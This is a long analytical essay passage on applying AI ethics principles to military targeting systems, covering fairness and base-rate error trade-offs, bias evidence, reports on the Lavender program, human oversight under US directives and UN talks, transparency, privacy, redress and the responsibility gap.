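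The last meaning of fairness concerns how soldiers and civilians share danger. Soldiers can often make civilians safer by accepting more risk, for example by going close enough to see who is in a house before anyone fires. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, gave a controversial account in 2005 of how much risk soldiers should accept when a state fights terrorism. They argued that the state must protect its own civilians first, then foreign civilians in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, and only then foreign civilians outside its control. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, so the state needs a strong reason to risk his life. They held that it has no comparable responsibility for people it does not govern, and they blamed the danger to those people on the terrorists who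 fight from among them.

Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer objected in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009, using an imagined case in which Hezbollah fighters seize a kibbutz near the Lebanese border and hide among the people there. These people are Israelis in one version, and friendly foreign volunteers, foreign protesters, or Lebanese villagers in the others. Margalit and Walzer held that Israeli soldiers should take the same care, at the same risk to themselves, in every version, because these people are protected as noncombatants, whichever state they belong to. Kasher and Yadlin are right that states owe their citizens more than they owe strangers, but a duty to do more for one's own people does not obviously include permission to shift their danger onto others. A father who may buy his daughter a better bicycle helmet than other children have still may not push another child into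 the road to get his daughter out of it.

Engineers take a side in this dispute whenever they set how much evidence a system needs before it treats someone as a threat. A low threshold on a sentry system protects the soldiers on the base but endangers shepherds who walk past it. Removing the crew from a weapon changes the dispute more deeply, because if waiting for a clearer picture risks only a drone, even Kasher and Yadlin's ranking gives no reason to fire early, unless soldiers elsewhere depend on the shot.

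### Why the Pentagon's advisers wrote "equitable"

The European experts and NIST were concerned with discrimination and, to some extent, unequal error, and neither list includes a requirement that a fight be fair. The principle behind the European requirement mentions a just distribution of benefits and costs, which one could stretch to cover soldiers and civilians, but the requirement itself does not mention it.

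In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board named the second of its five AI principles for the Pentagon "equitable" rather than "fair" because of a departmental mantra that "fights should not be fair". The Board explained that the department seeks an unfair advantage over any possible enemy because this makes the enemy less likely to start a war.

Under the principle, the department should take deliberate steps against "unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people, in both combat and non-combat systems. The Board added that the principle might apply more to non-combat systems, since the department already intends to harm its adversaries. Its examples are administrative, such as software that picks officers for promotion and could learn from biased records. A recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned had favoured men, probably because most of the applications it learned from came from men.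 In Idaho, a judge ruled in 2016 against a formula that allocated benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not shown recipients the formula, which contained flawed data and statistical errors.

The change of word is harmless, since researchers on fair algorithms never wanted armies to fight on equal terms. The suggestion about non-combat systems is a mistake, because intending to harm adversaries is no reason to worry less about civilians whom a system misidentifies as adversaries. Their deaths are a clear case of bias inadvertently causing harm, and far worse than a missed promotion. The Board returned to these civilians only briefly, when it explained why it thought some bias was desirable.

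### Whether some bias is wanted

The Board wrote that "not all bias is bad" and wanted systems to be "appropriately biased" so that they target certain enemy combatants more successfully and do less harm to civilians. In support, it cited *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) by the philosophers Danks and London, which separates unobjectionable biases from those that call for a response. In the paper, bias simply means deviation from a standard. An estimate can deviate from the true value in a population, which is a statistical bias, and a judgment can deviate from a moral or legal norm. One therefore has to specify the standard before asking whether a bias is wanted.

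A system that marks enemy fighters and leaves civilians alone does what the rule of distinction requires, so it is unbiased by that standard. It is heavily biased only in comparison with picking people at random. The Board's claim is true in this second sense but has little content, because any system that selects for something is biased in that way.

Deliberate caution is a better example. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a man on a roof is a fighter, but a designer has the system report 40% because the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt. The report is statistically biased, but it brings the system's behaviour closer to the legal standard. If the Board meant this, it was right, although a designer could achieve the same thing more honestly by having the system report 60% and requiring a much higher probability before anyone fires.

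A system can also treat people unfairly when its statistics are accurate. In many guerrilla wars most fighters are young men, so a system that gives weight to sex and age may estimate probabilities well while putting every young man under suspicion. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the political scientist Chandler (2021) points out that a sample can mirror a population perfectly and still contain gender bias, because the population itself is unequal. Chandler expects that a system trained on data from the war in Afghanistan would probably mark men of military age as targets and women and children as non-combatants, because soldiers there often judged who was an acceptable target by age and sex.

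The Board's principle covers only unintended bias, so it does little about this danger if the bias is deliberate, as when a commander orders a system to treat every man of fighting age as a fighter. SIPRI limits its definition of bias in the same way. The commander's order would still be illegal because it would violate the rule of distinction, but an auditor working through the fairness entry could miss it.

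Danks and London add that no single remedy fits every bias. Engineers can correct some biases in the algorithm, but others require the person using the results to adjust. For example, an operator who knows that a recogniser marks men with rifles too readily can insist on other evidence.

### Two districts

A system that applies the same rule to every group can still produce very different results for each. Suppose districts A and B each have 100,000 adults, and fighters make up 5% of them in A and 0.5% in B. A system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians in both districts, so its false positive rate, the share of civilians it wrongly marks as fighters, is the same in each.

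In A, the system flags 4,500 fighters and 950 civilians, so about 17% of the people it flags are civilians. In B, it flags 450 fighters and 995 civilians, so about 69% are civilians. The system works no worse in B. It wrongly flags only a small percentage of B's many civilians, but they outnumber the flagged fighters because B has so few fighters.

| Case | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged | False positive rate |
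|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| District A | 4,500 | 950 | 17% | 1% |
| District B | 450 | 995 | 69% | 1% |
| B adjusted to match A | 450 | 95 | 17% | about 0.1% |
| A adjusted to match B | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% | about 10.5% |

Civilians in both districts can call the system fair, because each has a 1 in 100 risk of being wrongly flagged. But an officer who has to act on a flag can rely on it far more in A, where flags are usually right, than in B, where they are usually wrong. The engineers could make flags equally reliable by cutting B's false positive rate to about 0.1%, but civilians in A would then face ten times the risk of civilians in B. They could also wrongly flag another 9,000 people in A, which would make flags there as unreliable as those in B.

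### Why the measures of fairness conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is general. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) summarises the result, a classifier cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups whose base rates differ. Here the base rate is the share of fighters in a district, and the predictive value is the share of flagged people who are fighters. The result does not apply to a perfect classifier, because it makes no errors.

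The proof takes one line of counting. Let *p* be the share of fighters in a district, *t* the share of fighters whom the system flags, *v* the share of flagged people who are fighters, and *f* the false positive rate. For each adult in the district there are *tp* flagged fighters, hence *tp*(1 − *v*)/*v* flagged civilians. Dividing by the share of civilians, 1 − *p*, gives:

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

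The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is 5/95 in A and 0.5/99.5 in B, so it is about ten and a half times as large in A. If *t* and *v* are the same in both districts, *f* must differ by the same factor.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for systems that give each person a score instead of a flag. They considered three properties, which *The Myth of Complete AI-Fairness* (2021) also lists as things people expect of a fair system. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that in each district 30% of the people with a score of 30% are fighters. The other two concern balance. The average score of civilians should be the same in both districts, and so should the average score of fighters.

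If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a district must equal its share of fighters, which is 0.05 in A and 0.005 in B. Suppose fighters score 0.6 on average in both districts. In A they contribute 0.03 to the district's average, and the remaining 0.02, spread over the 95% who are civilians, gives civilians an average score of about 0.021. The same calculation for B gives about 0.002. Civilians in A therefore score about ten times as high on average as civilians in B, even though the scores are calibrated in both districts. Calibration, equal average scores for fighters and equal average scores for civilians can all hold together only if the districts have equal shares of fighters or the system identifies everyone perfectly.

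Both theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because its error rates were unequal, and its makers replied that it was calibrated. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects ProPublica's measure, arguing that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fair procedure. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* is similarly sceptical, reading the theorems mainly as a clash between several flawed criteria and not as a deep limit on fair machine learning.

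This scepticism is partly right for targeting. Equal false positive rates do not make an attack in B acceptable, because a person flagged there has a 69% chance of being a civilian. Even in A the chance is about one in six, which is far from negligible when the next step is a missile. But the false positive rate still matters to the people who live under the system, because it measures their risk of being flagged by mistake. A shopkeeper in A can fairly complain of facing ten times the risk of a shopkeeper in B merely because of who lives nearby.

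The complaint is a reason to protect the shopkeeper in A better, never to mark more people in B. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off and nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many methods for fair machine learning do this in practice. This can be tolerable in lending, where a bank may equalise its errors by granting some loans it would otherwise have refused, which at least benefits the borrowers. Nobody benefits when a weapon system wrongly flags another 9,000 civilians in A. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also describes a 2016 method that equalises error rates with partly random decisions. Using it to raise an error rate in a targeting system would amount to picking extra civilians at random.

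Better options all reduce errors, though most have drawbacks. Operators could require stronger evidence for a flag in B. If the system then found only 60% of the fighters there, it would flag 300 instead of 450, and the additional 150 it missed might go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. Margalit and Walzer disagree with their opponents about who should bear that danger. Analysts could also check each flag independently. If they cleared nine out of ten wrongly flagged civilians and no fighters, about 18% of the people still flagged in B would be civilians, roughly the same share as in A without any check. Or the army could choose not to use the system in B, which is often the fairest choice where fighters are rare.

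### Evidence on bias in military systems

The two districts show what can go wrong, but researchers have published very little about how often it does. In a project note, the Geneva security institute DCAF (2026) warned that AI-enabled systems may amplify existing biases, particularly gender bias. The project consists of expert meetings and a planned collection of model language for military doctrine. The disarmament campaigner Acheson (2025) made the same claim at a UN event in October 2025, in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*. Civilian studies make the claim plausible, but testing it requires measurements from military systems.

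SIPRI's study from August 2025 is much more detailed about how the harm would happen. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and brought 15 people together in Stockholm to discuss hypothetical cases. They described how a biased system may misidentify civilians as targets or fail to detect them.

Misidentification often begins with a proxy, an indirect sign of something the system cannot observe. A developer might treat prepaid phone cards, or groups of men carrying guns, as signs of membership in an armed group. But in some places ordinary people use prepaid cards, and men carry guns to hunt or to fire in celebration. People with certain disabilities may not respond to a shouted order, and a system not trained on this behaviour could class it as hostile. The workshop also considered a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) that held its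 fire when someone raised both arms. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures.

Planners cannot count civilians whom a system has missed, and this distorts their judgement of proportionality. A recogniser trained without pictures of wheelchair users may overlook them. War makes this worse, because the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, and data from before the war will not reflect the change. SIPRI's researchers also mention systems that infer the presence of civilians from phone activity. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a tool of this kind in Gaza, where the Israeli army reportedly tracked more than a million phones on a map of 620 blocks to monitor the evacuation of the north. Power cuts and damaged networks disconnected many phones. A family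 that could not charge its phone might disappear from the map while still at home, and the risk would be greatest for people who already had little access to phones or electricity.

SIPRI's researchers set aside cases in which a system misses lawful targets, such as women fighters, because these pose no humanitarian risk. The omission matters a little for fairness between civilians, since a recogniser that has learned to find only men will mistake only male civilians for targets. Their main practical suggestion avoids the statistical puzzles by keeping AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated places and limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Most of the experts they consulted favoured this. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a shorter account of the work, Bruun and Bo write that bias will probably appear in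 subtler ways than policy debates suggest. The SIPRI study gives good reasons to look for bias, but its evidence consists of expert judgement and invented cases, and it does not measure any system's error rates.

Nine states, including Austria, Canada and Mexico, also jointly warned in 2024 that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities. UNIDIR published Mohan and Cho's factsheet *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). However, SIPRI found that the concern had not reached the final documents of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

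Chandler noted in 2021 that evidence of bias in civilian AI was easy to find but that less research existed on military uses. One of Chandler's cases is an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks to spear balloons. Red balloons represented enemies and other colours represented civilians, and some of the tanks speared both. The exercise tested how the cadets chose to use a weapon, but it left out the hardest part of the problem, which is telling enemies from civilians in a real war, where they aren't colour-coded.

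### The reports about Lavender

The most detailed public claim about a military system's error rate comes from Israel. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, which described a program that reportedly helped the Israeli army choose people to bomb in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist that the program rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 by the likelihood of being a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people.

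Human Rights Watch thinks the tool probably uses positive-unlabeled learning, based on a lecture by an Israeli officer about this tool or one that uses the same technology. Developers start with people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm looks for features these people share, then searches for the same features in everyone else. The head of the intelligence unit concerned suggests in a book that such features might include being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, developers cannot calculate a false positive rate from the data alone. Someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

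The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. The other 10% were wrongly marked. This is the same measure as the 17% and 69% in the two districts, not the false positive rate, which is the share of unaffiliated people who were marked. If 10% of the 37,000 marked people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people out of roughly 2.3 million residents, a false positive rate of less than 0.2%. An official could quote either "10%" or "under 0.2%" for the same mistakes.

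Even the 10% error rate depends on a loose standard, because the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. One source said that the developers had labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If the checkers used a similarly loose label, the army could lawfully attack fewer than 90% of the people marked. The 10% rate also applies only to the threshold used when the sample was taken. The army reportedly lowered the threshold on days when it had run out of targets, and more police and civil defence staff then appeared on the list.

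For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man. One officer spent about 20 seconds on it. The army assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women, so a marked woman was probably a mistake. This check can catch women marked by mistake but not men. If adult men make up about a quarter of Gaza's residents and all 3,700 errors fell on them, their false positive rate would be about 0.7%, roughly four times the rate for the whole population.

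Women and children were still in danger because, according to the officers, the army usually bombed marked men at home. Two of them reported that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If the man was not a militant, the attack brought no military advantage to weigh against those deaths. So a comparison of the risks to men and women has to count everyone a strike kills, not only the people on the list.

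The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army might attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that the army assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If so, the analysts would remove some errors before any attack, and 10% would not be the error rate of the strikes.

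The reply fits poorly with the lecture. In it, the Israeli officer described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and setting a threshold, and said that the army first used the tool in 2021. But the officer also stressed that humans make the final decisions, and a lecture from early 2023 cannot show what analysts did in the war that began that October. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used its tools, or what other intelligence it combined them with. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

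The officers also gave one error figure for the whole of Gaza. Suppose, for illustration, that the software found 90% of fighters and wrongly marked 0.16% of civilians as fighters in every neighbourhood. Civilians would make up about 5% of the people marked where 3% of residents were fighters, and about 64% where 0.1% were.

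## Oversight, transparency, privacy and redress in a targeting system

When 64% of the people a program marks as targets are civilians, those civilians' lives depend on whoever checks its output. The European list includes such a check under its first requirement, human agency and oversight, but it was written mostly with borrowers, patients and job applicants in mind.

### Human oversight

The European experts tied oversight to an existing right in EU data protection law: software alone should not make decisions that have legal effects on people or affect them about as seriously. A missile strike surely affects people that seriously. The experts were less strict about the form of supervision. They wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and they also accepted overall command of a system as a form of oversight. A commander who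 switches on an autonomous weapon over a chosen area arguably has overall command of it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013 and that still has no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation, so that a drone, for example, breaks off an attack when the reason for it disappears. Second, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. An operator who presses the button but does not know how the software picks targets does not meet the second condition.

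Some defence researchers hold a similar view. Fraunhofer VVS's *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a position paper from a group of German research institutes, says that effective control requires a human who can understand and judge the entire situation, and that approving or rejecting a machine's proposal is not enough. By that standard, the Israeli officer who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a target had no effective control, even though he was in the loop in the European sense. But the paper points out that nobody can fight off a large swarm of drones by choosing each target individually. Control then has to come earlier, through limits on where, when and against what the weapon may act. In 2021 the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons listed such limits and noted that effective control need not be manual, according to McFarland's *Reconciling trust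 and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, uses a looser phrase. It requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon into an area hours before it attacks, without seeing the person it hits. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and American diplomats explained in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every context. This flexibility is sensible up to a point, because defending a ship against incoming missiles needs less deliberation than attacking a house, but it also makes the requirement very hard to violate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had kept the wording of its 2012 directive and missed a chance to make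 it clearer.

The directive is more exact about procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably leaves out a program that only suggests names for a target list. It also does not bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out, although the agency has used armed drones abroad. Much of the software that recommends targets to people therefore gets less scrutiny than machines that fire by themselves. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions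 on which these distinctions depend.

The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else to stop or request the operator's input. This protects the commander's plan and people whom nobody meant to attack, but not the intended target. Civilians rely on a separate paragraph that requires commanders to obey the law of war. In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, a submission to the Defense Innovation Board, the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that people who make grave decisions themselves have to pay attention to those affected and take them seriously, and that they can do this less well the further away they are. On his account, a target loses this attention when a machine decides. The European right against purely automated decisions serves a person's interest in receiving it, but the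 American phrase does not.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these phrases for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts drafts the text. According to the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will (2025), the group was still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. That phrase combines "judgment", the term the United States uses, with "control", the term campaigners use.

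On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report with elements for a possible agreement. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much. Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new, looser wording, if one sensor in a network spots a target, a second program confirms it and a third machine fires, the set of components that counts as the weapon may change from one attack to the next. Anyone who has to supervise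 "the system" would first have to find out which components it includes for each attack.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group was given 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it.

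No treaty yet specifies how much control a human must have over a weapon. In a working paper for the group's August session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature. This would make the question of control easier, because no machine would have to determine by itself who is a fighter, though one could still attack a tank and kill its crew without human approval. Fraunhofer VVS also discourages autonomous systems that target people, but considers an international ban unrealistic.

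### Robustness against an enemy

The people a weapon targets want it to fail, and the law of war permits them to use camouflage, decoys and jamming against it. Civilian developers also worry about hackers, but most people who use their products want them to work.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a test of a robot's person detector in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days improving the detector with US Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to reach the robot unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector caught none of them. It had learned what walking people look like, so a score from the first six days would have been almost useless for predicting how it performed on the seventh.

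The Pentagon's directive deals with adversaries' countermeasures better than the civilian checklists do. It requires a weapon to work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and the department wants AI that resists spoofing, meaning false signals. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures officials expect change so substantially that its earlier approval no longer covers it, whereas a civilian product rarely loses its approval because somebody has learned to fool it.

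Robustness against deception helps an army more reliably than it helps civilians. Engineers could catch the next person disguised as a fir tree by making the detector flag odd shapes, but it would then also flag a farmer carrying branches. When fighters dress as civilians, an army can stay hard to fool only by suspecting more real civilians or by taking longer over each decision. Suspecting more people improves the detection rate but also raises the false positive rate.

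The European list also requires a fallback plan, which works differently in war. A delivery robot that encounters a problem can stop and wait. But if a munition breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact with its operator, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. In Ukraine, jamming has been one of the main reasons for building drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. The directive requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator when it cannot stay within its limits. This requirement protects bystanders more than any other part of robustness, but it is also the part engineers will feel the most pressure to weaken.

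### Who gets an explanation

Someone who has been refused a loan can use everything the European list includes under transparency, such as being told that an AI system was involved, but a person on a target list probably won't learn that the system exists until they are attacked, if at all.

The Pentagon's version requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. The term covers only operators, testers and lawyers within the department. Some secrecy is necessary, but how much depends on who is asking for information and when.

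Crews need an explanation before they fire, in a form they can absorb in seconds. A demonstrator for the European fighter programme FCAS shows what such an explanation might look like. Its screen labels a vehicle as a Russian air defence system with a probability of 83%, marks the parts it has recognised as a cannon and a radar, and offers buttons for further checks. Using every button takes away most of the speed that the software was meant to provide, but an operator who skips them all has to trust the 83% figure without checking it. If the software has mistaken a pipe for a cannon, the marked parts also do not explain why. The obstacles here are time and the difficulty of explaining a neural network at all. Secrecy is not one of them, since the crew already has clearance.

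Investigators have more time and need more material. After a mistaken strike, they would want the sensor images, the software version, what the operator saw, and the threshold above which the program marked people that day. The threshold is easy to overlook. If commanders lower it whenever they run short of targets, as the Israeli officers described, and nobody records the change, investigators can't tell whether an error came from the software or from the order to accept weaker evidence. An army can keep these records without revealing anything to its enemy. But its investigators usually belong to the same army, so showing the records only to them reassures few people outside it.

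Courts can examine secret evidence in closed session, as they do in terrorism cases. Governments often resist this in cases about air strikes, arguing that the evidence would expose intelligence sources or that judges should leave military decisions to the executive. Courts can address the first argument through the way they handle evidence, but the second would keep the case out of court even if every document were public.

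Secrecy is most justified towards the targets themselves. If people learn that changing phones often raises their score, fighters will keep their phones. But a nurse who changes phones often would need the same information to stay off the list. An army cannot give it to her without giving it to the fighters, so she cannot correct a mistake about her before it kills her. Armies do already give civilians some information about places, though not about scores, because they have a duty to warn civilians of attacks when they can.

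This justification for secrecy weakens quickly after the strike. An army can tell a family that it killed the wrong man, and that software had marked him as a target, without revealing which features the software used. With those two facts, the family could seek an inquiry.

### Privacy

NIST describes privacy in terms of freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's power to consent to what others learn about them. A targeting system that works from phone records and drone video has to intrude on people and observe them closely. Nobody asks the residents of a war zone for consent, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. Lazar observes that software that makes decisions about people generally works better with more data about them, so its owners have a reason to keep collecting it. For a system meant to find a few fighters among two million residents, this means collecting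 data on nearly all of them.

This surveillance can be defended as protecting the people under it, but only if analysts actually use the data to clear people as well as to mark them. An army that watches a house for three days may notice the children and hold its fire, whereas planners who rely on phone signals may overlook a family whose phone is off. More privacy could then lead to more deaths, and most parents would choose to be seen, but they do not get that choice. The same file that shows a man is a father may also list his calls to a cousin in an armed group, which could make him a target.

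The other half of the European requirement, data governance, fits military use well. An old address or a mislabelled record can get people killed, so data quality matters at least as much as in a bank. Security matters mainly to the army, which wants to keep its intelligence from the enemy, but it also matters to the people in the files. In August 2021 The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized US military devices for identifying people by fingerprints, iris scans and facial images. The databases behind such devices included Afghans who had worked with American forces, and they had good reason to wish that someone had considered the risk of the devices being seized earlier.

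### Redress after a mistake

When a lender in the United States turns down a borrower, the borrower is entitled to the specific reasons. In the European Union, when software alone makes a serious decision about someone, that person can demand that a human review it, give their side and contest the result. If the lender was wrong, the borrower may still get the loan. The European list's provision that people should be able to obtain redress builds on such arrangements.

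The family of someone killed in a mistaken strike is in a much worse position. No appeal can restore what it lost, and it first has to find out who fired. Under the First Additional Protocol, a state that violates the law of war may have to pay compensation, but governments have generally treated this as an obligation between states that individuals cannot enforce in court. An honest mistake is also often not a violation. The attackers may have broken no rule if they took feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the person they killed was a fighter.

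American law, for example, offers little redress for deaths in military strikes. The Foreign Claims Act lets foreigners claim for damage by US forces, such as a road accident, but excludes combat. When relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen in 2012 sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the strike was a political question it had no power to decide. Families can still hope for an *ex gratia* payment, which the military gives to express sympathy without admitting liability. Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments from 2020, but the Pentagon made none that year. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military offered $6,000 for each death.

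The best-documented recent case involved no targeting AI. On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for hours, mistook its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber, and killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. Journalists reconstructed his day, and within three weeks the Pentagon admitted the mistake. It promised condolence payments and help with moving abroad. An inspector general found no violation of law, and nobody was punished. Most families don't have the international press investigating their case, and if software had picked out the car, they would also have to prove what the software did.

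### The responsibility gap

The Kabul crew and its commanders could at least be asked why they took the car for a bomb. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that with a machine there will be nobody to ask. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn and whose makers can therefore no longer predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops. With a human pilot this would be a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

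1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers, if they disclosed the risks, because an autonomous machine will by its nature make choices they did not foresee.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, who ordered the mission but did not control which people the machine chose to attack.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
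5. So an army may not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared them to child soldiers, who act on their own but are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do.

Lazar makes a more modest claim that covers more systems. When AI makes decisions, responsibility is spread among the designers, the people who assembled the training data, those who started the system and those with final authority over it. Responsibility is also diluted, because none of them could fully foresee the result. Lazar accepts that the machine may decide correctly more often than a person would, but he argues that when things go wrong, people want someone to blame, partly because the prospect of blame makes everyone more careful and partly because blaming wrongdoers has value in itself.

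Michael Robillard denied in 2018 that there is any responsibility gap. He argued that an autonomous weapon doesn't really decide anything and only carries out the decisions of the people who built and deployed it, so those people are responsible. His argument has some force even for systems that learn, because unpredictability does not usually excuse the user of a dangerous thing. Someone who fires an inaccurate rocket at a barracks in the middle of a town is not excused because he had no idea where it would land. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility can be shared along the chain of command, as armies already do when an officer answers for the conditions under which subordinates act. A commander who approves a target list knowing that a tenth of its entries are wrong is responsible for those errors, regardless of who wrote the code.

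Both replies cover errors that somebody expected or should have expected, but they are weaker for Sparrow's own case, in which a weapon passes every reasonable test and then does something nobody had imagined. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject his first premise. They argued in 2016 that what matters is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. If regulators set a proper standard and the makers meet it, some deaths may be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a freak storm.

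I find this reply persuasive about accidents. The Kabul strike supports it, because human crews also kill people in ways for which nobody is officially to blame. If armies may use human pilots despite this, the possibility of blameless deaths cannot by itself rule out machines. But the reply depends on a regulator with a standard, and no such regulator exists for weapons. Someone must also be willing to say in advance how many wrong deaths are acceptable.

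When software advises a human, the danger is that the wrong person gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A sergeant who has 20 seconds to approve a target could easily become one. The draft agreement in the UN talks says that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, a provision that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. This rules out the machine as one of Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility, though hardly anybody had proposed it, and leaves open which humans should be held responsible.

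In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made the most useful proposal for the family. War crimes require intent or recklessness, which may be missing when a machine goes wrong. Crootof therefore suggested "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. This does not satisfy the wish to blame someone, and as long as it requires a violation, it would not cover every reasonable mistake. But it separates compensation from punishment, so the state is clearly the one that should pay even if nobody deserves to be punished.

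### Social and environmental well-being

Weapons cannot meet a requirement to benefit all human beings, because they do not benefit the people they kill. They can still be required to benefit the population an army defends, as air defences do when they stop a missile from hitting a city. An army can therefore ask whether a system makes its own society safer over time. The system may not do so if rivals respond by building the same thing, or if governments start wars more readily because they expect to lose fewer soldiers.

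The European experts also wanted developers to consider effects on democracy. Lazar warns that AI can shift power between governments and citizens, and between governments and foreigners. A program that ranks a whole population by suspicion would also work on the population of the army's own country, and a legislature could reasonably ask about that possibility before paying for such a program.

The environmental half of the requirement is easier to apply to weapons. The First Additional Protocol prohibits methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature, but few attacks reach that threshold. Engineers can do more through ordinary design choices, such as using less toxic materials and making munitions that don't leave explosives in the fields. A target recogniser is software, so there is little to assess besides its electricity use, and efficiency is little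 reassurance in a system that helps select targets.

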